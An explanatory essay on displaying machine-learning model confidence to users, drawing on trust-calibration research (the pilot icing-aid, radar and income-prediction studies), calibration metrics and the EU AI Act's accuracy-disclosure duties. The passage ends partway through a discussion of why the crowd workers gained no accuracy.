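# Showing users a machine-learning model's confidence: does it make systems more trustworthy in use?

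## Why designers are told to show a model's confidence

A machine-learning model finds statistical patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Hospitals use such models to sort scans, banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and universities use them to match students' questions with answers. Many models also compute a probability that each output is correct, which developers call the model's confidence. Software often doesn't display this number, but designers are commonly advised to show it to users, on the grounds that "malignant, 85%" gives a doctor more information than "malignant" alone.

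Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argued at length that developers should disclose how uncertain each prediction is. They said research on transparency had concentrated on explaining why a model behaves as it does and had mostly overlooked uncertainty. Schmitt, Wambsganss and Janson (2022), in *Designing for Conversational System Trustworthiness*, also called communicating model confidence a promising way to make systems more trustworthy, but they found the evidence on such measures scarce and inconclusive. The evidence is still mixed.

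### Opacity and uncertainty

Designers are told to show a model's confidence because users face two problems, opacity and uncertainty. Opacity means that users cannot inspect how the model produced an output. A loan officer, for example, cannot retrace a credit score that a neural network computed from thousands or millions of learned weights, as she could if a colleague had worked it out on paper from income and debts. Uncertainty means that a statistical model will be wrong in some share of cases, and users do not know which ones because a wrong score looks the same on the screen as a right one.

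Bhatt and colleagues trace a model's uncertainty to two sources, using a model that helps diagnose breast cancer as their example. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a clinical test often raises false alarms, training the model on more patients won't make the test's results more informative. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the training records include few young women, the model has little basis for its outputs about them, and more records of young women would help. Most models represent only aleatoric uncertainty, so their confidence can stay high for the kinds of patients the training data hardly covered, even though a doctor would most want a warning about those patients.

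A confidence score does little to make a model less opaque. The doctor who reads 85% still does not know what in the scan produced the output. Since she cannot check how the model reached it, she gets an estimate of how often outputs like this one are right. Bhatt and colleagues argue for providing this estimate because an explanation of a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong.

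### From disclosure to a better decision

The argument for showing a model's confidence is that users can learn from it where the system's limits lie. Their trust, which might otherwise rest on the maker's reputation or the look of the screen, should then come to match the system's reliability. They should accept the outputs that merit acceptance, check or reject the others, and make better decisions than they would without seeing the model's confidence.

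The argument is sound for an ideal user, and we can quantify it with decision theory. Suppose, as Bhatt and colleagues do, that missing a cancer is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that the patient has cancer. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, reporting "healthy" has an expected harm of 100*p*, and reporting "cancer" has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Reporting cancer is therefore less harmful on average when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A doctor needs to see the probability to apply this rule, because the label "healthy" may cover one patient at 0.1% and another at 30%.

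Each step in the argument is an empirical claim about real users, and any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

Probabilities can be hard to understand. In a 2010 survey in the United States and Germany that Bhatt and colleagues cite, 20% of participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Using words instead of numbers does not solve the problem. Readers of the United Nations climate panel's report took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 60%, but the panel's guideline reserves the phrase for more than 90%. Even people comfortable with percentages tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, and they prefer an 80% chance of survival to the equivalent 20% chance of death.

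The argument also requires users' trust to track the system's reliability, but their trust may not do so. Some users could take any uncertainty figure, high or low, as a sign of honest engineers and trust the system more. Others could read any uncertainty as weakness. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool that shows the stage of a patient's cancer with 95% error bars so wide that they include early-stage cancer for many healthy patients. Doctors might then override the tool every time, even when it is right. In 2020, the link between uncertainty estimates and trust in automation was "relatively unexplored", according to the same review.

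Well-placed trust does not guarantee a better decision. A doctor may know exactly which outputs to doubt but have no further test to order and no information that the model lacks. In those cases she needs complementary knowledge, meaning knowledge that makes a person right where the model is wrong.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and performance

Studies of disclosure have measured several different things and called them all trust. Much of the vocabulary for telling them apart comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. They define trust as an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research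 on Trust in AI* (2023), a later review, gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical system's predictions.

People are more likely to rely on a system they trust, but trust alone does not determine whether they do. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Another may trust it moderately but keep to manual control because she is more confident in herself. Lee and See treat this self-confidence as a particularly important influence on reliance. Workload also affects reliance. Researchers therefore cannot infer reliance from a trust questionnaire, or trust from a record of what people did.

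Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits that the automation could have brought. Following earlier authors, Lee and See call the crew's inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the operators' rejection of capable automation "disuse".

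Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whether or not anyone trusts it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020) define it relative to a "contract", a stated thing that the user counts on the model to do, such as predicting correctly or treating groups of people equally. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. They call a user's trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse would change the trust. A polished interface can therefore produce unwarranted trust even in an excellent model. The definition suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the model's actual quality, and measuring it again.

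The test applies to confidence displays because a percentage on a screen is itself part of the interface. If users trust a system more because a decimal figure looks scientific, they would still do so if random scores replaced the real ones, and their trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk. In their view, asking people whether they trust a model on a task where errors do no harm measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This standard is hard for laboratory studies to meet, because their participants often stand to lose little.

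A commuter's use of a navigation app illustrates the differences between trustworthiness, trust, reliance and task performance. Suppose the app picks the fastest route on eight mornings out of ten, which is a fact about its trustworthiness. The commuter's opinion of the app is her trust, and driving the route it displays is reliance. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the app on the eight good mornings and takes another route on the two bad ones. Her task performance is the time she gets to work.

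A driver who is new in town may think poorly of a navigation app and follow it anyway. If she thinks highly of it, she may follow it on ten mornings and sit in traffic on the two when its route is bad. Or she may sense which two mornings are bad and choose a side road that is just as slow. Her reliance on the app would then be appropriate every day, but she would arrive no earlier than if she had always followed it.

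Trust calibration means matching trust or reliance to how reliable the system is, and the match can be coarse or fine. A commuter who follows the app on eight mornings picked at random has matched its overall reliability but doesn't know when to follow it. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust separates levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A confidence score for each output is meant to supply the information this finer matching needs.

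### What a confidence score has to get right

Whether the score can do so depends on properties of the model that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct over many cases. A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own output on one case. A model's calibration, as distinct from the calibration of a user's trust, is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct at that confidence.

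Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who trusts the number expects ten errors but gets thirty. Underconfidence also causes problems. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that hands a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the system were underconfident, it would waste the doctor's limited time on cases it had right. If it were overconfident, it would keep cases it should have handed over, and patients would get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they needed.

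A popular summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts a model's outputs into bins by stated confidence, computes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the total number of outputs, *M* is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of outputs in bin *m*, acc(B_m) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. The invented model below has 200 outputs in three bins, and the first bin is the example above.

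| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.15, or 15 points. Across all 200 outputs, the model's average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 72.5%, a difference of only 5 points, because the underconfident bin partly offsets the overconfident one. The ECE avoids this offsetting by using the absolute value of each bin's gap. However, it depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and because it is a weighted average, a severe gap that affects few outputs barely raises it.

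A low ECE also does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that gives every output 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But the score cannot help a user decide which answers to accept, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Bhatt and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model that assigns everyone the population's average rate is perfectly calibrated but makes no useful predictions.

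This model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones (some papers call it metacognitive sensitivity). A second model might also be right on 75 of 100 cases, but report 95% confidence on 60 cases, getting 57 right, and 45% on the other 40, getting 18 right. Both models are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly picked correct output has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the constant model, no better than a coin toss, and 0.82 for the second.

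This difference can affect how many decisions a user gets right. A user working alone might be right 70% of the time on any kind of case. With the constant model, her best policy is to accept every output, which yields 75 correct decisions. With the second model, she can accept the 60 high-confidence outputs and decide the other 40 cases herself, which yields 57 + 28 = 85. This gain depends on her being better than the model at the cases it finds hard. If she is right on only 45% of those 40, as the model is, she ends with 57 + 18 = 75, the same as if she had accepted everything.

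Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point using a model that performs no better than chance overall but is more often right on some types of case than on others. A user who knows the pattern can anticipate the model's errors and has grounds to trust it on particular cases, although its accuracy has not changed. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness concerns the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They mention calibrated probabilities as one way to make those patterns available to users. As the constant model shows, calibration alone is not enough, because the probabilities must also vary with the model's chances of being right.

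### One figure for the system, or one for each output

A developer can disclose a system's reliability as a single overall figure ("correct in 75% of tests") or as a separate figure for each output. Schmitt and colleagues make the same distinction between accuracy, which describes a model over a distribution of cases, and the confidence level of a single prediction. System-wide accuracy helps a hospital choose between products, or a user decide whether to consult a system at all. It gives users no reason to treat one output differently from another, so the user in the example above could not have used it to raise their correct decisions from 75 to 85.

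A system's overall accuracy comes from past tests, and it applies to new cases only to the extent that they resemble the tested ones. A confidence score is specific to each case, but it is the model's own estimate, and a user who sees one output at a time has no quick way to check it. Developers can combine the two by publishing how often past outputs at each confidence level were correct.

Confidence can also shape what users see without being displayed. When a system hands doubtful cases to a doctor, the developer sets a confidence threshold below which the system gives no answer. Users see a sign of the model's confidence only when the system declines to answer, and the threshold determines how many errors and refusals they get.

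### Who asks for disclosure

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by the European Commission, issued non-binding guidelines for trustworthy AI. Jacovi and colleagues list the guidelines' key requirements, which include human oversight, transparency, accountability and technical robustness, one factor of which is "a high level of accuracy". Schmitt and colleagues read the guidelines as recommending openness about a system's capabilities, limitations and levels of accuracy.

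The EU's AI Act makes part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. It requires transparency because of the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems (*Recital 72*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Providers, who develop the systems, must give the information to deployers, such as the hospital or employer that uses a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to include the level of accuracy against which the provider tested and validated the system and which deployers can expect, together with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people.

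This is the accuracy of the whole system, given in a document for the organisation. Neither article requires a provider to show a confidence score with each output to the person who reads it. Article 13 comes closer by requiring that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that enables deployers to do this, and must describe the technical measures that help them interpret outputs as part of human oversight. A provider could meet these duties partly by displaying confidence scores, but the text does not prescribe a method or mention the calibration of such scores.

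The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety law (Council of the EU, 2026). The stand-alone fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

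## Pilots and an icing detector: confidence updated during flight

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft in flight. They told half of the pilots only the aid's overall reliability, a single figure like the accuracy that the AI Act makes providers declare. They showed the other half a continually updated figure for the aid's confidence. The pilots who saw the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls.

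### What wrong advice costs in icing

Ice on the wings or tail reduces lift, adds drag and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Pilots have few good ways to notice it early. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project, funded mainly by NASA, to build a better detector. Of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered the project's survey, 93% said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, although they cannot always see every surface, such as the tailplane. The engineers therefore used a neural network to estimate how badly ice has degraded the aircraft from measurements such as airspeed, the wing's angle to the airflow and the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces. Sarter worked on the project's cockpit displays.

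An earlier experiment in the project tested what pilots do when such an aid is sometimes wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups, and each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. One group had no aid, one had a status display that indicated where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. The displays were right 70% of the time.

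Either display helped pilots when its information was accurate, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with one stalled 18% of the time when its information was accurate and 89% when it was not. Inaccurate information did so much harm partly because the two kinds of stall need opposite responses. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a wing stall and raise it to recover from a tailplane stall, so acting on a wrong diagnosis can deepen the stall.

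Pilots made fewer errors with inaccurate status displays than with inaccurate command displays. A status display leaves the pilot to work out the response, which may give her a chance to notice that the diagnosis is wrong. Bragg and colleagues still thought commands might be better when a pilot has to act immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favoured status displays when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

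These stall rates allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid would have to be to do more good than harm. If *p* is the chance that its information is right, the expected stall rate with the aid, in per cent, is

$$18p + 89(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.7 this comes to about 39%, which is worse than the 30% for pilots without an aid. The aid breaks even when *p* is about 0.83. This estimate assumes that the same stall rates hold for every kind of icing approach, which they may not. If they do, a pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time should ignore it. If she could also tell when its advice had a better than 83% chance of being right, she could follow it in those cases and ignore it otherwise.

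### A fixed figure against a changing one

McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that could supply this information. They divided 30 instructor pilots into two groups of 15, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving-base simulator. According to Price's (2012) Clemson University dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, the fixed group knew that the aid was right 70% of the time overall, while the updated group saw a line graph of the aid's confidence on the current task and the four before it. McGuirl and Sarter defined this confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy".

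The updated group performed the task better. They had fewer icing-related stalls, and according to Price, the fixed group's errors on the main task were about twice theirs. The updated group also relied on the aid differently, as they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely too, a result that concerns their beliefs about the aid rather than their trust in it.

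The change in reliance suggests how the display helped. The fixed group had only the system-wide figure of 70% for every piece of advice, and according to Price they more often followed the aid when they should not have, especially when their workload was high. With a changing figure, a pilot can be wary of low-confidence advice before acting on it. If she follows it anyway and the aircraft keeps shaking, the low confidence and the shaking both give her reason to think the diagnosis was wrong, and she may abandon it while she still has time to recover.

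The pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy are harder to explain, because the fixed group was told the overall figure and still estimated it less precisely. Perhaps these pilots relied less on a number they had heard once than on the successes and failures they remembered from 28 approaches.

McGuirl and Sarter gave both groups information about the aid's reliability, so their study did not test whether either kind of disclosure is better than none. The updated group saw the aid's recent history as well as its current confidence, so the benefit could have come from the current value, the trend or both.

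An extra display could also have distracted the pilots. To check for this, McGuirl and Sarter had them watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not demand more of the pilots' attention. Price rightly objects that a test everyone fails cannot reveal a difference between the groups, so the display's effect on attention remains unknown.

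### Changing the format of the display

Later experimenters showed system confidence in other formats and to people who were not pilots. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to look for an enemy target in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present (75%, 50% or 25%) as a number on a coloured bar. These figures were well calibrated, because the percentage of images that contained a target matched the stated confidence at each level.

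The students' answers closely followed the aid's stated confidence. On high-quality images, they reported a target 77% of the time at 75% confidence, 52% at 50% and 34% at 25%. They also made more false alarms as confidence rose. When there was no target, they reported one 63% of the time at 75% confidence, compared with 36% without the aid. Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice when they would otherwise have been right.

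False alarms alone, however, do not show that the students made a mistake, because anyone who gives weight to a 75% figure will report more targets, and some of those reports will be wrong. Total accuracy is a better test. The published averages imply that the students were right about 70% of the time at the highest confidence level, but reporting a target every time would have scored 75%. The students had matched how often they said "target" to the aid's confidence, without knowing well enough when to depart from it.

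The students also put more trust in the same percentage when the aid had a more favorable label, even though its quality was the same. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete. On low-quality images at 75% confidence, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in about 20 of 24 trials, and those with the "obsolete" one in about 18, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

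Price directly compared formats for displaying confidence. She suspected that people read confidence more easily from a face, as they do in conversation, than from a number, so she drew cartoon faces that ranged from sad to happy. In a first experiment, 29 young adults identified confidence levels while playing a block-matching game. They were slower with the faces, taking about 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a pie chart that included the number.

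Her main experiment tested whether the format of the confidence display affected decisions. One hundred young adults used an aid to choose prescription drug plans. Each question set criteria such as a low deductible and a monthly premium under $325, and only one of the 15 plans on the screen met them all. The aid suggested a plan, and the participant had 45 seconds to agree, disagree or look at other possible answers first. Four groups saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart, labelled categories or a face, and a fifth group saw no confidence display.

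The format had no significant effect on participants' rated trust, reliance, accuracy or time taken. Price also found no difference in a planned comparison between the groups with a display and the group without one.

Price also varied whether the displayed confidence was accurate. In one block of 30 questions, suggestions labelled 25%, 50% and 75% were right at those rates. In the other block, suggestions were right 67% of the time whatever the label. She scored reliance from 1, for rejecting a suggestion at once, to 4, for accepting it without looking at alternatives. The table gives the average scores. The group without a display answered questions from the same three confidence levels but did not see the labels.

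| Confidence level | Truthful block, display | Truthful block, no display | Untruthful block, display | Untruthful block, no display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

In the truthful block, participants relied less on the aid when it was more often wrong, even without a confidence display, because the table of plans contained everything they needed to check a suggestion. The scores rose a little more steeply for people with a display, and their reliance was more closely correlated with the aid's reliability (0.28 to 0.32, depending on the format, against 0.21 without a display), but the correlations did not differ significantly. With about 20 people in each group, Price could easily have missed a modest benefit.

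Price concluded from the untruthful block that participants had relied on the confidence figure when they should have ignored it. But the group without a display also relied on the aid least at the 25% level, even though they could not see the label and the aid was no less reliable there, so some other difference between the questions probably explains much of the pattern.

Neither of these later experiments repeats McGuirl and Sarter's comparison. Spain and Bliss included trials with no aid, but none in which the aid gave advice without its confidence, so they could not separate the effect of the confidence from that of the advice. Price had a group without a display, but told participants only that the aid was "mostly reliable", with no overall percentage.

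### Which other users might benefit

The pilots' results may differ from Price's because the pilots could not check the aid as easily. Price's participants could compare a suggested plan with the criteria in the question, so a confidence score added little. Pilots cannot inspect the tailplane from their seats, so a sign that the diagnosis is doubtful is more useful to them. Their training also gives them complementary knowledge that an amateur who saw the same low confidence would lack.

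Pilots also find out quickly whether a response is working. In the simulator, a wrong response produced physical symptoms that the pilot could act on during the same approach. Over 28 approaches, she could also learn whether high confidence usually went with good advice. Many users of machine-learning systems don't get this kind of feedback. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she may never learn whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. A confidence score could still inform her first decision, but it could not help her reverse a bad one in time.

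High stakes may have made the pilots more attentive. The simulator posed no danger, but a mistake with ice can be fatal in real flight, and instructor pilots have professional reasons to take a stall seriously. The students in the radar experiment were earning course credit, and people who lose little by being wrong may not make the effort to use a confidence score well.

The sample was also small, with only 15 pilots in each group. Each group flew 420 approaches, but approaches by the same pilot are not independent tests. A few unusually skilled pilots in one group could have considerably changed the size of the difference between the groups. The result is good evidence that updated confidence can help experts in a cockpit, but a weak basis for predicting how much.

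The benefit also depends on the displayed confidence being accurate, a condition McGuirl and Sarter included in their definition. A real detector might not meet it. The project's neural network was very accurate in 230 simulated flights, but Bragg and colleagues attributed this mainly to their model of the forces on the control-surface hinges and warned that such accuracy might not be available in practice. They also found that long waves in the atmosphere can reduce an aircraft's performance in a way that resembles icing. If the network mistook such a wave for ice and reported high confidence, the display would encourage a pilot to follow a wrong diagnosis.

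## Guessing incomes with a model's help: better-placed reliance, no better decisions

The pilots who benefited from McGuirl and Sarter's display were experts whose training gave them a way to recover when the icing aid was wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran a similar comparison with online crowd workers, who had no such advantage. The workers guessed strangers' incomes with a model's help, and half of them saw how confident the model was in each prediction. Those who saw the confidence score relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions were no more accurate.

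### The income task

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read profiles of people from the 1994 United States census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. A profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation, years of education and marital status. It also showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000, which was 5 for executives and managers, for example. These numbers gave novices some knowledge of the subject, but the workers still had to combine all eight into one prediction.

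The model was trained on data from the same census and was right on 84% of records it had not seen. The experimenters wanted more doubtful cases than a random sample would contain, so they divided the range of confidence from 50% to 100% into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each. A well-calibrated model should be right on about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the cases in these bands, or 75% overall, which matches the model's accuracy in the experiment.

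The design had three factors with two versions each, which made eight groups of nine workers. Half of the workers saw the model's confidence, worded as a frequency (correct "N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one"). Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to delegate a case without knowing the prediction. Half worked with a version of the model that did not use marital status, and they knew that they had this information and the model did not.

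Workers began with 20 practice cases. After each one they saw the right answer and the model's prediction, and at the end they learned their own accuracy and the model's over the last ten. So even the workers who never saw a confidence score had an overall accuracy figure for the model, much like McGuirl and Sarter's fixed group. In each of the next 40 cases, workers made their own prediction, saw whatever information their group received, and chose between their prediction and the model's. They then found out whether they and the model had been right. Workers earned $3 plus 5 cents for each correct final answer, and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

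### Reliance followed confidence, but accuracy did not rise

The main measure was how often workers switched to the model. For workers who saw its predictions, this was the share of disagreements in which they gave up their own answer for the model's. For the others, it was the share of all cases they delegated to the model. Zhang and colleagues call this a measure of trust, but Papantonis and Belle (2025) object in *Why not both?* that it mainly measures reliance.

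Workers who saw the confidence score switched more often overall (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. The increase occurred mainly when the model's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, though below 60% workers who saw it seemed to switch slightly less.

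This dependence on the confidence band was much clearer statistically than the overall increase (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). Workers without the score switched at about the same rate in every band, so they had apparently not learned which predictions to doubt, despite practice and feedback on every case.

The score had the same effect on workers who could not see the model's prediction. This was a stricter test, because they had to decide on the confidence alone, without judging whether the prediction looked plausible. Knowing that the model ignored marital status did not significantly change how often workers switched. That was reasonable, since the reduced model was right 83% of the time on new records, only one percentage point less than the full model.

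On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time, and only 14 of the 72 scored below 60%. Their final answers were more accurate when the model was more confident, but showing them the confidence score did not significantly change their final accuracy or the gap between it and the model's.

The bonuses give a rough idea of how accurate the workers were with the model's help. The average bonus was $1.16, which works out to 28 correct final answers out of 40, or 70%, if only those 40 cases earned money. By that estimate, their accuracy with help was halfway between their own accuracy and the model's, and they would have done better by always choosing the model's answer.

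### An explanation instead of a score

Designers often recommend explaining a prediction as another way to help users judge it. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine new workers a bar chart of how much each attribute had shifted the prediction towards a high or a low income. They compared these workers with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the confidence score and one that had seen only the prediction.

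Workers who saw the model's confidence score switched more often than those who saw only its prediction (p = .011) and those who saw an explanation (p < .001). Workers who saw an explanation did not differ significantly from those who saw only the prediction (p = .66), and their switching rate stayed level as the model's confidence rose. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

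The chart did in principle contain the information the workers needed, because the model is unsure when the bars for a high income and the bars for a low one nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning check whether the biggest bars make sense instead of adding them all up. Being married is a sensible reason to predict a higher income, and it can have the biggest bar whether the model is 55% or 95% confident.

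This comparison is weaker than the first experiment. It involved only 27 people, and the experimenters recruited the explanation group separately instead of assigning workers to the three groups at random. They also tested only one kind of chart. The result gives little reason to think this chart helps, but it doesn't show whether a simpler explanation would.

### When switching to the model pays

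Zhang and colleagues called it puzzling that the workers got better at judging when to rely on the model but made no more accurate decisions. They suggested that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so when the workers doubted the model, their own guesses were no better.

Take all the cases in one confidence band. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right whenever the worker and the model disagree. Let *m* be the share of cases in which only the model is right, *h* the share in which only the worker is right, and *b* the share in which both are. The model's accuracy in the band is *b* + *m*, and the worker's is *b* + *h*. If she switches to the model in every disagreement, she gains the first kind of case and loses the second, so her accuracy changes by

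$$m - h = (b + m) - (b + h)$$

The gain from following the model in a band therefore equals the model's accuracy in that band minus the worker's own.

The workers were, on average, less accurate than the model in all five confidence bands, although the gap was smaller where the model was unsure. Switching to the model's prediction therefore helped even in the lowest band. A rule based only on the confidence score can treat bands differently, but it cannot separate the cases within a band. For the average worker, no such rule could beat always following the model, which would have given her 75% accuracy without any confidence score.

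The outcome would be different for a person who is more accurate than the model where it is unsure. Suppose the model's predictions fall into two confidence bands of equal size, and it is right 55% of the time in the lower band and 95% in the upper one. The table gives the accuracy of two imaginary people who follow the model only in the upper band. Without the model's help, Person A is equally accurate in both bands, while Person B, like the crowd workers, is less accurate than the model in both.

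| | Lower band | Upper band | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Person A alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Person A, following the model in the upper band | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Person B alone | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Person B, following the model in the upper band | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |

Person A ends up more accurate than either she or the model would be alone. Person B uses the confidence score in the same way but ends up less accurate than the model. She is right to doubt predictions that are correct only 55% of the time, but her own are correct only 50% of the time. Her lower overall accuracy than Person A's doesn't fully explain the result. If she were right 65% of the time in both bands, her overall accuracy without the model would still be 65%, but the same policy would raise it to 80%.

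Zhang and colleagues had tried to create such an advantage by hiding marital status from one version of the model, but this lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, so the other attributes must have carried most of the same information. Everything else the workers knew about the task came from the numbers beside the attributes, which the experimenters had calculated from the model's training data, so the workers had little knowledge to add to the model's.

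By the same algebra, accuracy can improve without better-placed reliance. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. People were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Showing the model's accuracy or explaining its predictions made people accept more of its predictions, whether right or wrong, and their decisions improved. With a 36-point gap, almost anything that makes people follow the model more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot its errors.

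### What users need to know about themselves

The person in the example needs to know more than the model's confidence. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk by one of the experimenters, writes the choice as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let *P*<sub>m</sub> be the chance that the model is right, *P*<sub>h</sub> the chance that the person is right, *R* the reward for a correct answer and *L* the loss for a wrong one. Relying on the model is worth *P*<sub>m</sub>*R* − (1 − *P*<sub>m</sub>)*L*, and relying on oneself is worth *P*<sub>h</sub>*R* − (1 − *P*<sub>h</sub>)*L*. The difference is

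$$(P_m - P_h)(R + L)$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should follow the model whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, however much is at stake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) judges reliance by the same standard, which is to go with the person or the AI on each case, whichever has the higher expected score.

A calibrated confidence score estimates the model's chance of being right, *P*<sub>m</sub>, but users must estimate their own, *P*<sub>h</sub>, and may do so badly. A worker who sees that the model is right "6 times out of 10" may feel that she can do better, although she would be right only half the time on such profiles. Liao notes that people's self-confidence affects their estimate of their own chances, and that unjustified self-confidence leads them to rely on AI too little.

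Designers could try to estimate how likely the user is to be right. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a method that infers a person's decision rules from a sample of her past decisions. She corrects the rules if they misrepresent how she decides. The system then applies them to similar past cases with known answers and calculates how often she would have been right. This estimate can be compared with the model's confidence, but the designer must collect decisions from each user and have enough similar cases with known answers.

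Theoretical work also suggests that a calibrated score may not be enough for good decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some settings, a rational person who uses calibrated confidence scores can never make the best decisions available. She can if the scores also fit, in a particular mathematical sense, with her confidence in her own predictions, a property the paper calls human-alignment. This does not mean that the person and the model make the same mistakes. In data from four decision tasks, decisions were better where the scores were more closely aligned. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also makes the best policy easier to learn.

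### Small groups, novices and cheap mistakes

The algebra limits how much the confidence score could help the average worker, but the workers were probably below that limit. They could have raised their accuracy from about 70% towards 75% by following the model more often. Why did the extra switching at high confidence not produce even a small gain?

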